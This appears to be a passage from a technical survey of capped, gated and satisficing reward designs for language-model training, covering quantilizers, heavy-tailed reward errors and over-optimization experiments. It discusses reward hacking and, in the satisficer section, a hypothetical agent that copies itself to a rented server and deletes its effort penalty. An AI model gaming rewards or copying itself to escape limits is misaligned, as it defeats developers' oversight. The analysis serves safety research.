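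If every aspect has a threshold, something else must serve as v₀. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest closeness to the starting model. The goal of training is then to find the smallest change that makes every aspect good enough, which is nearer to Simon's idea than maximizing helpfulness subject to a few limits. *LACONIC* (2026) applies constrained training to reply length.

These constraints apply to averages, so, like a target for average length, they don't guarantee anything about a single reply.

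### The minimum and the product

All-must-pass rules apply to each reply separately. With the minimum, a reply's reward is its lowest aspect score, so improving any other aspect leaves the reward unchanged. The product and the geometric mean rise when any aspect improves, unless another aspect scores zero.

The closest relative of engineers' desirability functions in language-model training comes from drug design. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, train language models to modify molecules, using GRPO and a geometric mean of property scores. A property that needs improving gets an S-curve that scores 0.5 at its threshold. A property that should stay within a range from L to U gets two S-curves multiplied together:

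σ(a(U − y)) × σ(a(y − L))

Here y is the property's value and a sets how steep the edges are. The researchers make a proportional to 5/Δ, where Δ is half the width of the range. If a equals 5/Δ, the score is 0.99 in the middle of the range, 0.92 halfway to either edge, 0.50 at the edge and 0.007 at a distance Δ outside it. This function gives higher scores to values closer to the middle, whereas a box function would score 1 everywhere inside the range.

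A second version of the method uses a smooth approximation of the minimum, −(1/k) log(e^(−kr₁) + e^(−kr₂) + …). When k is large, the result is almost equal to the minimum. With k = 10 and scores of 0.3 and 0.9, over 99% of the incentive is to raise the lower score. Unlike the geometric mean, this formula works with negative scores.

### Gates

A gate makes the reward for one aspect depend on the score for another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) count a reply's secondary score r₂ only if its main score r₁ is at least t, and otherwise set r₂ to 0. The reply is still rewarded for r₁ in either case. They recommend a gate when one aspect is much easier than another, because a model may keep pursuing the easier one even after a developer raises the other's weight.

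The difference from an all-must-pass rule is clearest when both aspects are pass or fail, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with correctness and brevity:

| Rule | Wrong and long | Wrong and short | Correct and long | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Minimum or product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate on correctness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Li and colleagues prove a result about the sum's row in a simplified model of GRPO, where the language model can write either a reply that is sure to be short but is seldom correct, or one that attempts the problem and sometimes fails. They show that training with any rule that treats correctness and brevity alike, and rewards one success more than none, ends up favouring the short reply, whichever kind of reply was more common at the start.

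The minimum and the product avoid this result, because a reply that is only short gets no reward. But in the same simplified model, both kinds of reply are equally likely to be both correct and short, so the product gives no reason to prefer the real attempt. If no reply can be both correct and short, the product is always zero. The gate favours the real attempt, because a correct but long reply still gets some reward.

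Gates have their own weak point. Once the main aspect passes, the secondary score counts in full, and it has no ceiling unless the developer adds one. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a gated reward in which a wrong reply earns 0 and a correct one earns

1 − α × σ((length − average)/spread)

where the average and spread come from the model's own correct replies to that prompt. With α = 0.5, a correct reply of average length earns 0.75, and one that is two standard deviations shorter earns 0.94. The curve flattens at both ends, but the average moves. As replies get shorter, yesterday's short reply becomes today's average one, so the pressure to shorten never runs out. A ceiling limits optimization only if its reference stays fixed.

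Developers can also apply a reward term only when the whole group of replies to a question meets a condition. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists a length penalty that applies only to questions the model answers correctly on every attempt. It also lists a bonus for correct replies below a length threshold and wrong replies above it, which encourages the model to keep working on problems it hasn't solved.

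### How the incentives compare

In the table below, "below" means that an aspect is not yet acceptable, and "above" means that it has more than it needs.

| Rule | Gain from improving an aspect below its range | Inside the range | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Hard ceiling at the bottom of the range | Constant | None | None |
| S-curve centred on the bottom of the range | Small far below, largest near the range | Shrinking | Almost none |
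| Squared distance from a target | Largest far below | Small | Negative, and growing |
| "At least" constraint | Rises while the average is too low | Falls to zero | None |
| "Exactly" constraint | Rises while the average is too low | Changes until the average settles at the target | Becomes negative |
| Minimum | Full for the worst aspect, none for the others | Same | Same, unless the score has a ceiling |
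| Geometric mean of desirabilities | None until the limit | Larger for weaker aspects | None with a ceiling, negative with a target |
| Gate (secondary aspect) | As in a weighted sum if the main aspect passes, otherwise none | Same | Same, unless the score has a ceiling |

The logarithm of the geometric mean is an average of log desirabilities, so it favours improving weak aspects. Raising a desirability from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.41 to that aspect's logarithm, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.12. A weighted sum of desirabilities would treat the two improvements alike. An aspect at its maximum desirability of 1 has a logarithm of zero and can't add anything more.

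A desirability reward is therefore a sum of transformed scores. Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, it uses a transform that shifts the incentive towards the weakest aspect, and it has a veto when any desirability is zero. Developers who use the logarithm need to handle the veto carefully, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no training program can use as a reward.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues add log-sigmoid scores, which gives a softer version of the veto. If people judge the aspects independently, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that a reply beats its reference on all of them. Suppose one reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the first reply has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both aspects and the second about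 45%, so training on the transformed sum favours the first.

However, an S-curve never reaches zero, so this rule limits compensation without ruling it out. A reply 5 points below its harmlessness reference loses about 5 points of reward. If its helpfulness score only matches the reference, raising that score can recover at most 0.69 points. But when both scores are far below their references, each additional point on either score adds almost a full point of reward, so the rule behaves like an ordinary sum.

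The choice between the geometric mean and its logarithm also matters, even though both rank replies in the same order. Suppose one model always writes replies with an overall desirability of 0.5, and another scores 1 on 60% of its replies and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average desirability, 0.6, so a veto within each reply doesn't stop a model from making up for failed replies with excellent ones. If the developer uses the logarithm and replaces zeros with 0.01, the first model has the higher average, −0.69 against −1.84.

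### Ceilings and two-sided targets for reply length

A one-sided ceiling gives no extra reward for increases past a set level, whereas a two-sided target also penalizes them. The difference matters whenever another part of the reward rewards the same increases.

Suppose a developer wants replies of about 200 words. A one-sided length score rises in a straight line from 0 at no words to 1 at 200 words, then stays at 1. A two-sided score rises the same way but then falls back to 0 at 400 words. The reward also includes a helpfulness score with a bias towards length, which adds 0.1 for every 100 words regardless of quality.

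| Length in words | One-sided score | Two-sided score | Length bias | One-sided total | Two-sided total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,300 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

With the one-sided score, the total keeps growing after 200 words, because the ceiling limits the length score but not the bias. With the two-sided score, replies of 300 and 400 words get a lower total than one of 200. But the length score can't fall below zero, so a rambling reply of 1,300 words gets a higher total than the ideal one. A penalty without a floor would prevent this. So would multiplying the two scores, because a length score of 0 would then make the total 0.

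The shape of the penalty affects where training settles. A squared penalty is nearly flat close to its target, so if the length score for a reply of n words is 1 − ((n − 200)/200)², the bias moves the best length from 200 to 220 words. With the straight-line score in the table, the best length stays at 200 until the bias is five times as strong, apart from the loophole for very long replies.

The brevity reward in Li and colleagues' experiment was also a one-sided limit. It gave no extra reward for going below 199 tokens, but it did not penalize an 8-token guess either.

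In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) tried both kinds of length reward on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each training prompt requested a length between 100 and 4,000 tokens. The two-sided version, L1-Exact, gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token above or below the requested length. If the request is 1,000 tokens, a correct reply earns 1 at 1,000 tokens and 0.85 at 500 or 1,500. A wrong reply of exactly 1,000 tokens earns 0, so a correct reply earns more unless its length is very far off.

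The other version, L1-Max, treats the requested length as a maximum. A wrong reply earns 0. A correct reply earns 0.5, plus α for each token below the requested length or minus α for each token above it, with the total kept between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003 and the request is 1,000 tokens, a correct reply earns 0.35 at 1,500 tokens, 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 500. This reward is softer than a strict limit, but it doesn't set an acceptable range, because shorter correct replies keep earning more. Aggarwal and Welleck intended this so that the model would use fewer tokens where it could.

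L1-Exact missed the requested length by about 3% on average in mathematics and by 20 to 40% in other subjects. Its accuracy was about 1% below the same model's when trained without length control. L1-Max matched that model's accuracy, often using as few as half the tokens L1-Exact used. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute L1-Exact's lower accuracy partly to its spending the same number of tokens on easy and hard problems. The comparison between L1-Exact and L1-Max isn't quite even, because L1-Max was made by training the finished L1-Exact for 120 more steps.

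A two-sided target suits length because a reply can be too long. It makes less sense for correctness, since more is always better. The case is less clear when a reward model scores correctness, because a two-sided target then penalizes unusually high scores, which might come from excellent replies or from replies that exploit an error in the reward model.

### When every reply scores the same

Limits and ceilings make it more likely that all the replies to a prompt earn the same reward. In GRPO, the standard deviation of those rewards is then zero and the advantage is undefined, so implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. If training includes a KL penalty, these replies affect training only through that penalty, as *ExTra* (2026) proves.

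Requiring a reply to pass every aspect makes it much more common for all the replies in a group to fail. Suppose a reply passes each aspect half the time, independently. With one pass-or-fail aspect and eight replies per group, all eight fail in about 0.4% of groups. With four aspects and a reward given only when all four pass, a reply succeeds one time in 16, and all eight fail in about 60% of groups. The rewards in those groups don't show which reply came closest to passing.

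*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that during training, models performed worse when they failed every attempt on a larger share of problems, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence that the missing signal causes the poor performance, because a weaker model would fail more problems anyway. The problem also occurs outside GRPO. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards vary little between a model's replies, training can be extremely slow even if the reward model is perfectly accurate.

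A group also gives no training signal when every reply passes. If a model passes 95% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups of eight. Those groups waste computation if the developer wants to keep improving correctness, but the lack of signal is intended if the developer chose a ceiling because higher scores are unreliable.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies for uninformative groups, including replacing them with new samples, predicting which prompts to skip, and basing advantages on the model's uncertainty about each token. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses adding artificial replies with a score of 0 to a group in which every real reply scored 1. In a group of eight real replies, adding one artificial reply gives each real reply an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight raises it to 0.97, although according to the paper a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.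 This remedy doesn't suit an aspect with a deliberate ceiling, because it would restart the reinforcement that the ceiling was meant to end.

Soft ceilings create the opposite problem, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Four replies scoring 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993 get the same advantages, from −1.34 to +1.34, as four scoring 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Tiny differences on the flat top of an S-curve can therefore affect training as much as large differences elsewhere. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that this division magnifies noise when scores are close together, and reports better results without it when rewards are noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) finds that prompts with little variation in reward get disproportionately noisy updates.

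A nearly saturated aspect usually has little influence on a summed reward because the other aspects vary more. But Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, standardizes each aspect separately before adding them, so that replies with the same total can get different advantages. This would magnify tiny differences on a nearly saturated aspect to the same scale as differences on the others. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* addresses this kind of imbalance by reweighting each aspect according to how saturated it is. A hard ceiling avoids the problem because all replies above it get exactly the same score on that aspect.

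When few replies can meet a strict limit, developers can replace it with partial credit. Aggarwal and Welleck chose a gradual length penalty because they considered it necessary for GRPO to learn. Verma recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, and adds a gate on correctness later if the model starts to exploit the combined reward. Partial credit weakens the limit's veto, because a reply that fails one aspect can still earn reward from the others. Developers could start with partial credit and tighten the limits as the model improves, which would restore the veto once enough replies can pass.

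## What theory says about bounded and non-maximizing goals

A ceiling on a proxy reward gives up some real improvements to avoid false ones. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Best-of-n sampling is simple enough that we can calculate this tradeoff exactly.

### A ceiling on the best of n replies

Suppose a developer uses best-of-n sampling with a proxy score U that equals a reply's true value V plus an independent error X:

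U = V + X

True values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the score is capped at 2, every reply scoring 2 or more counts as equally good, and the developer picks one of them at random. Once n is large enough for some reply to reach the cap, the chosen reply is worth, on average, the mean true value of all replies scoring 2 or more. Writing more replies doesn't change that mean.

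If the error is also normal with a variance of 1, about 8% of replies reach the ceiling, and their average score is 2.64. Value and error have the same spread, so each contributes half of the score on average, and these replies have an average value of 1.32. Without a ceiling, the best of 1,000 replies has an average score of 4.58 and an average value of 2.29. The ceiling therefore reduces the possible gain by about 40%.

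The result reverses if the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve near the middle but produces extreme values far more often. About 3% of its errors are above 10, which practically never happens with the normal distribution. The highest score among 1,000 replies is typically in the hundreds, nearly all of it error. The reply with that score has a true value close to 0, compared with 0.51 for a reply chosen from those above the ceiling.

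| Replies to choose from | Normal error, no ceiling | Normal error, ceiling of 2 | Cauchy error, no ceiling | Cauchy error, ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.32 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

With Cauchy error and no ceiling, choosing from more replies makes the result worse, which is over-optimization in the sense that Gao and colleagues measured. The ceiling stops the decline, but it has to be in roughly the right place. Replies scoring above 4 are worth 2.21 on average with normal error but only 0.27 with Cauchy error, so raising the ceiling from 2 to 4 helps with normal error and hurts with Cauchy error. A developer who doesn't know how the errors are distributed can't tell whether raising the ceiling will help.

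The same averages apply to ideal training on the capped score with a KL penalty. As the penalty weakens toward zero, the best possible model approaches the starting model restricted to replies that reach the ceiling, with their relative probabilities unchanged, so its average true value approaches 1.32 or 0.51. Real training may not get there, because the capped score doesn't stop the model from drifting among those replies. If the reward also includes other aspects, they will break the ties, and any errors in their scores will affect which replies the model favors.

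### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of these results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The Cauchy distribution is heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is *light-tailed*.

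Kwa and colleagues consider replies that score at least t, and ask how their average true value changes as t rises. If the error is independent of the true value and has a light enough tail, the average true value grows without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average falls back to that of an unselected reply. They note that choosing at random among replies above a threshold could describe a satisficing agent. A ceiling keeps t fixed, so it avoids the limit in which the gains disappear.

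A KL penalty doesn't give the same protection. Suppose the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t³. Training could raise the share of replies scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which adds at least 10 to the average score at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the share that scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, at a divergence of only 0.0003. Training can therefore raise the average proxy score by any amount while the model hardly differs from the starting model and its replies hardly improve.

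Capping each reply's reward removes this loophole, because a score of a million then earns no more than a score at the ceiling. The loophole remains if training caps only the average reward. Kwa and colleagues consider training that applies a bounded function, such as an S-curve, to the average and adds a KL penalty. Every near-optimal model then has a true value close to the starting model's, because a few extreme scores raise the average with the smallest KL penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues' constraints also apply to averages, so they could have the same problem. For example, one reply in a thousand with a score of 10,000 is enough to raise an average from 0 to a threshold of 10.

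Kwa and colleagues tested how heavy the tails of reward scores are in practice. They used two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, to score tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. The researchers also used an optimizer to search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. If a model used the best of these in 1% of its replies, its KL divergence from its starting point would be 13.35, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible sequence, and other reward models may behave differently.

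Gao and colleagues found over-optimization despite light tails, which would seem to make ceilings unnecessary. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true value are not independent in real reward models. In their example, replies with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a variance of 4, and all other replies have no error. The highest scores then mostly go to mediocre replies. Replies scoring above 2 have an average true value of 0.57, and those scoring above 4 average only 0.32. At still higher thresholds the average rises towards 1, not to 0 as stated in the paper. A ceiling can therefore help even when no error is extreme.

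Clipping a reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If a developer clips its reward, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. A floor is therefore dangerous when extreme failures can really happen, though a ceiling still makes sense if extreme scores are probably mistakes.

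### Quantilizers

A developer can set the threshold as a share of the options instead of as a score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the problem of maximization using an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

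Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people usually do or what a language model usually writes. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top share q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If actions can cause harm that the proxy leaves out, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the harm is. For example, if one in a million replies from the base distribution is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 writes a disastrous reply at most once in 10,000 replies.

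The ceiling in the best-of-n example works like a quantilizer whose q is the share of replies that reach the ceiling, which was 8% with normal error. It therefore makes no reply more than about 13 times as likely, however many replies the model writes. Ordinary best-of-n sampling can make a reply up to n times as likely, or 1,000 times with 1,000 replies.

The essay *when to use quantilization* sets out the conditions under which this is the best strategy. The proxy may miss harms of any size but no benefits, and the base distribution's average hidden loss must be at most some known amount k. The guaranteed value is then the average proxy score of the top share q, minus k/q. Suppose proxy scores are normal with a variance of 1, and k is 0.01:

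| Share of actions to choose from | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| Top 2.5% | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is highest at around 2.5%. Being more selective than that raises the proxy score only slightly but greatly increases the possible loss.

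Other assumptions favour other strategies. If no hidden loss can exceed a modest amount, the agent may as well maximize. If the proxy can miss both enormous harms and enormous benefits, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee, because a quantilizer could keep its harms but lose the benefits that offset them. Imitation can also be best when the top actions score only slightly higher than the rest. The essay leaves open whether useful real-world tasks meet the conditions for quantilizing.

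One reader of the essay compared the idea to grading teachers pass/fail when their pay depends on their students' test scores. With a suitable pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning have little reason to teach to the test, because they can expect to pass without doing so, but weak teachers still have a reason to. Similarly, a ceiling on a training reward should remove the incentive to exploit its errors on prompts where the model can already reach the ceiling honestly, but leave that incentive as strong as before on harder prompts.

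### Aspects that nobody scores

A proxy may measure some aspects perfectly and leave others out, rather than measuring everything that matters imperfectly, as in the cases so far. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this possibility. In its model, a person cares about several aspects, but the machine's reward includes only some of them. More of any aspect is better, and all of them compete for limited resources.

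Under these assumptions, if the machine's optimization converges, every unlisted aspect ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower an unlisted aspect and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify conditions under which the person's losses have no limit, provided that the unlisted aspects can fall far enough. No choice of listed aspects or optimizer prevents this.

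Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the reward. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 2 for each aspect in the reward and about 6.8 for each of the others, a total of 17.6. As it optimizes the reward, the total can rise to 20, when all four aspects are at 5, and then fall to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

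The proof assumes that the machine always gains from raising a listed aspect, which is no longer true with a ceiling. What happens next depends on what the machine does with the resources it doesn't need. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an *efficient* machine, which lowers an unlisted aspect only when that helps to raise a listed one. A wasteful machine might let the unlisted aspects fall to zero for no benefit. Putting a ceiling on both listed aspects gives these totals:

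| Ceiling on each listed aspect | Final total, efficient machine | Lowest total, wasteful machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 7 | 15.4 to 16.0 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 17.3 to 19.5 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 18.8 to 20.0 | 10.0 |

A ceiling limits the damage done by an efficient machine, and a low enough ceiling prevents it. With a ceiling of 5, the total always ends above its starting value. If the machine is wasteful, a ceiling makes the worst case worse, because the reward is the same whether the spare resources go to diversity and well-being or to nothing. So a ceiling removes the incentive to take resources from unlisted aspects, but it doesn't protect those aspects.

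Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes the same limitation in satisficing. A traveller who will accept any hotel room costing up to $150 doesn't distinguish between a room at $149 and one at $1, and ignores a rewards programme that isn't among the requirements. Satisficing also prevents a good result on one aspect from making up for an unacceptable result on another, but this protects only the aspects included in the requirements.

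Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose different remedies. One is to require the machine to leave unlisted aspects as they are, though they admit this is hard when those aspects are numerous and unknown. Another is for people to keep revising the reward, each time listing the aspects that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. If the machine is efficient and doesn't change things too fast between revisions, each round improves the total. For a language model, the second remedy would mean checking during training for qualities that have started to slip and adding them to the reward.

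### Aiming for a value or a range

Quantilizers and ceilings both treat higher scores as at least as good as lower ones. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Their agents have an *aspiration*, a value or set of values that some total, such as a number of apples or an amount of money, should reach on average. A higher total is not necessarily better.

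A household robot sent out for apples is an example with a single quantity. It can walk to the market and be sure of arriving, take a bus that gets there in time two days out of three, or stay at home. At the market it buys either three apples or six. Depending on how many it buys, it averages between 3 and 6 apples if it walks and between 2 and 4 if it takes the bus. If it stays at home, it gets 0. Its aspiration is an average of 2.5 apples.

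For each action, the robot first moves its aspiration to the nearest value that the action can achieve, which is 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying at home. It then picks one action with a value at or above 2.5 and one with a value at or below it, and chooses between them at random with probabilities that make the average 2.5. If it picks walking and staying at home, it walks and buys three apples with a probability of 5/6, and otherwise stays at home.

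If the robot considers the bus, no mixing is needed, because 2.5 is already within reach. The aspiration is a quarter of the way up the bus's range from 2 to 4, so when the bus arrives in time, the robot aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It buys three apples three times out of four and six otherwise. Because the bus is on time two days out of three, the overall average is again 2.5. This method always meets the aspiration exactly, as long as the aspiration is possible and the robot predicts the consequences of its actions correctly.

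However, meeting a target on average is not enough to make an agent safe. The robot could average 2.5 apples by buying the maximum of six on 5 days out of 12 and none on the others. If the quantity were the Earth's temperature, an agent could meet its target on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The step-by-step method makes moderate actions possible, but the agent still needs a reason to prefer them.

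Dima and colleagues extend the method to several quantities at once. The aspiration becomes a convex set, so every mixture of two acceptable outcomes is also acceptable. For example, a user might order ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent needs no weights because it never combines the quantities into a single score. The set already includes any trade-offs the user will accept.

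At each step, the agent selects one candidate action freely and several others that would pull the expected totals in different directions. It then calculates probabilities that keep the average inside the set while making the freely chosen action as likely as possible. The researchers suggest using the freedom left at each step for safety. The agent could favour actions that keep the totals from varying much, resemble a trusted default policy, or avoid situations where a malfunction could cause chaos. They propose using these measures only to make some actions more likely than others, because maximizing any of them could bring back the original problem.

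This is the closest theoretical counterpart to the engineers' acceptable ranges, but its ranges apply to averages and not to each trip, like Moskovitz and colleagues' constraints. A user can limit how often bad outcomes happen by setting a range for their probability, but can't make every outcome meet the specification unless that is feasible. The method also needs a model of the environment that predicts what each action can lead to. Language-model training has no such model for replies, although Dima and colleagues report promising preliminary results with agents that learn.

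### Objections to satisficing agents

Critics of satisficing argue that an agent with a modest goal might still behave like a maximizer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is met once its expected utility reaches a set level. Nothing in that goal prevents the agent from maximizing. If it can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximizer may even be the easiest way to succeed, since a maximizer will find whatever strategy works.

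A reader of the post supplied a case where a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can refuse and take 10 instead. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expectation before the toss is 8.5. As a maximizer she would take the 10, which raises her expectation to 9.

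The argument depends on whether the agent caps its expected total, as Armstrong's does, or caps the value of each outcome before averaging, as another reader proposed. Under the second rule, if Sally values 10 paperclips no more than 9, becoming a maximizer doesn't help her, because her expected value is 8.5 either way. The two rules also give different results for a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so the gamble satisfies Armstrong's agent, but it is nearly worthless to an agent that caps each outcome. Kwa and colleagues' results on capping averages also support capping each outcome, which in training means capping the reward for each reply.

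Another response is to add an upper limit. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017), the agent keeps its expected utility within a range, so a strategy that pushes it above the range is a failure. This rules out plain maximizing, but the agent may still mix an extreme strategy with deliberate inefficiency to bring the average down, as the shopping robot could. Armstrong concludes that this agent isn't really better than a satisficer.

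Such agents can also have reason to avoid information. Armstrong's *not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes an agent with a lower and an upper limit that would sometimes prefer not to learn something, because knowing it would move its expectation out of the range. This happens because the limits apply to the agent's own expectation. A two-sided length target on each reply doesn't create the problem, because the word count doesn't depend on the model's expectations.

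An agent whose reward is capped at ten paperclips can still raise its expected reward by making it more likely that it really has ten. Armstrong's 2011 post mentions an agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has, and a reader of the 2017 post imagined one that gathers endless resources to go from 99.9% certainty to 99.999%. Armstrong replied that an agent whose expected utility only has to be between 0.8 and 1 can stop at a 90% chance of success, though it isn't required to.

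A penalty for using resources would help. Raising the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.999% adds less than 0.001 to the expected reward, so an agent won't try if the extra resources would incur a larger penalty. The penalty has to cover all the resources that matter, which brings back the problem of unlisted aspects.

Even then, the agent might delegate the work. An AI with the goal of keeping exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and a small penalty for effort won't build a fortress around the bin, but it could rent a server, copy its own program there and delete the penalty from the copy. The copy would then work without limit to make sure the bin always holds 100. A reader of Armstrong's 2011 post raised a similar concern about a satisficer that builds a maximizing helper, which keeps working after the satisficer's goal is met.

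Defenders of bounded goals reply that the agent should be held responsible for whatever its helpers do. If it has several bounded goals, including limits on side effects, a helper that takes over a data centre to guard some paperclips would violate those goals. This reply works only if the agent can foresee what the helper will do and its goals cover the harm. It supports giving an agent many bounded goals, but it doesn't show that bounding them is enough to prevent such harm.

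The objections about self-modification and helpers apply to agents that plan ahead and can act on the world. They apply less to a reward cap in ordinary language-model training, where the developer's training program does the optimizing and a reply can't switch it off. They matter more when a model runs programs or starts other agents during training, because a capped reward is the same whether the model reaches the cap by modest or extreme means.

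## Experiments that cap or flatten reward scores

In theory, capping a proxy reward helps when the highest scores are mostly error and the cap is at roughly the right height. Fu and colleagues tested this on language models by comparing an S-curve with hard caps, other ways of rescaling the reward, and changes to the reward model itself. Most experiments of this kind, including theirs, bound one overall score, so they provide a lot of evidence about over-optimization but much less about balance among aspects.

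### The S-curve and its rivals

Fu and colleagues call their S-curve, σ(r − r_ref), Preference as Reward (PAR). By default it averages the results for ten reference replies, although using a single reference worked about as well. A result of 0.8 means that, by the reward model's estimate, the reply should beat the reference in four out of five comparisons.

The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. Fu and colleagues first produced a starting model by training Gemma2-2B to imitate the preferred replies. They also trained a reward model, which picked the preferred reply in about 70% of test pairs. They then optimized the starting model with PPO for one pass through the data, using a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.005). Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the optimized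 model's replies with the starting model's.

| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average length | Score on MT-Bench (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Raw score, standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Raw score, clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
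| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| S-curve (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score badly degraded the model's answers. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". In a later experiment, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with one to Las Vegas, and the model praised Caribbean beaches at length without giving a price.

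Three other methods changed the reward model but left its scores unbounded. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%, while the other two had win rates of zero. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, the win rates for min–max scaling and weight averaging fell, but PAR's stayed high.

The gap between 70.8% and 0.1% overstates how much PAR improves a model's quality, because it compares models at the end of a run. The raw-score run had a higher win rate earlier, and a developer who stopped it in time would have kept a usable model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that the choice of when to stop matters less. The shaped reward also levels off while the win rate is still high, so developers can use the plateau as a sign that they can stop.

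### The height and shape of the ceiling

Fu and colleagues also trained on the raw score with hard ceilings, including 5.0, for two passes. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy reward but improved the win rate, as did increasing the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. These are the most direct tests of a plain ceiling, and they support using one.

A bound alone did not prevent over-optimization. Fu and colleagues also tried an S-curve with a maximum of 1, shifted three points to the right so that it stayed nearly flat at first and then rose steeply. The model learned slowly and later over-optimized.

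A separate analysis suggests why. The reward model's estimated chance of winning matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements fairly well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score roughly 1.4 points above the reference, but was unreliable beyond that. If the shifted curve also takes the score minus the reference as its input, it is steepest three points above the reference, where the estimated chance of winning is 95%. Its slope there is about 17 times PAR's, so it gives the most additional reward for improvements that the reward model can't measure reliably. PAR also adds a little reward beyond 0.8, which a hard ceiling at that level would prevent.

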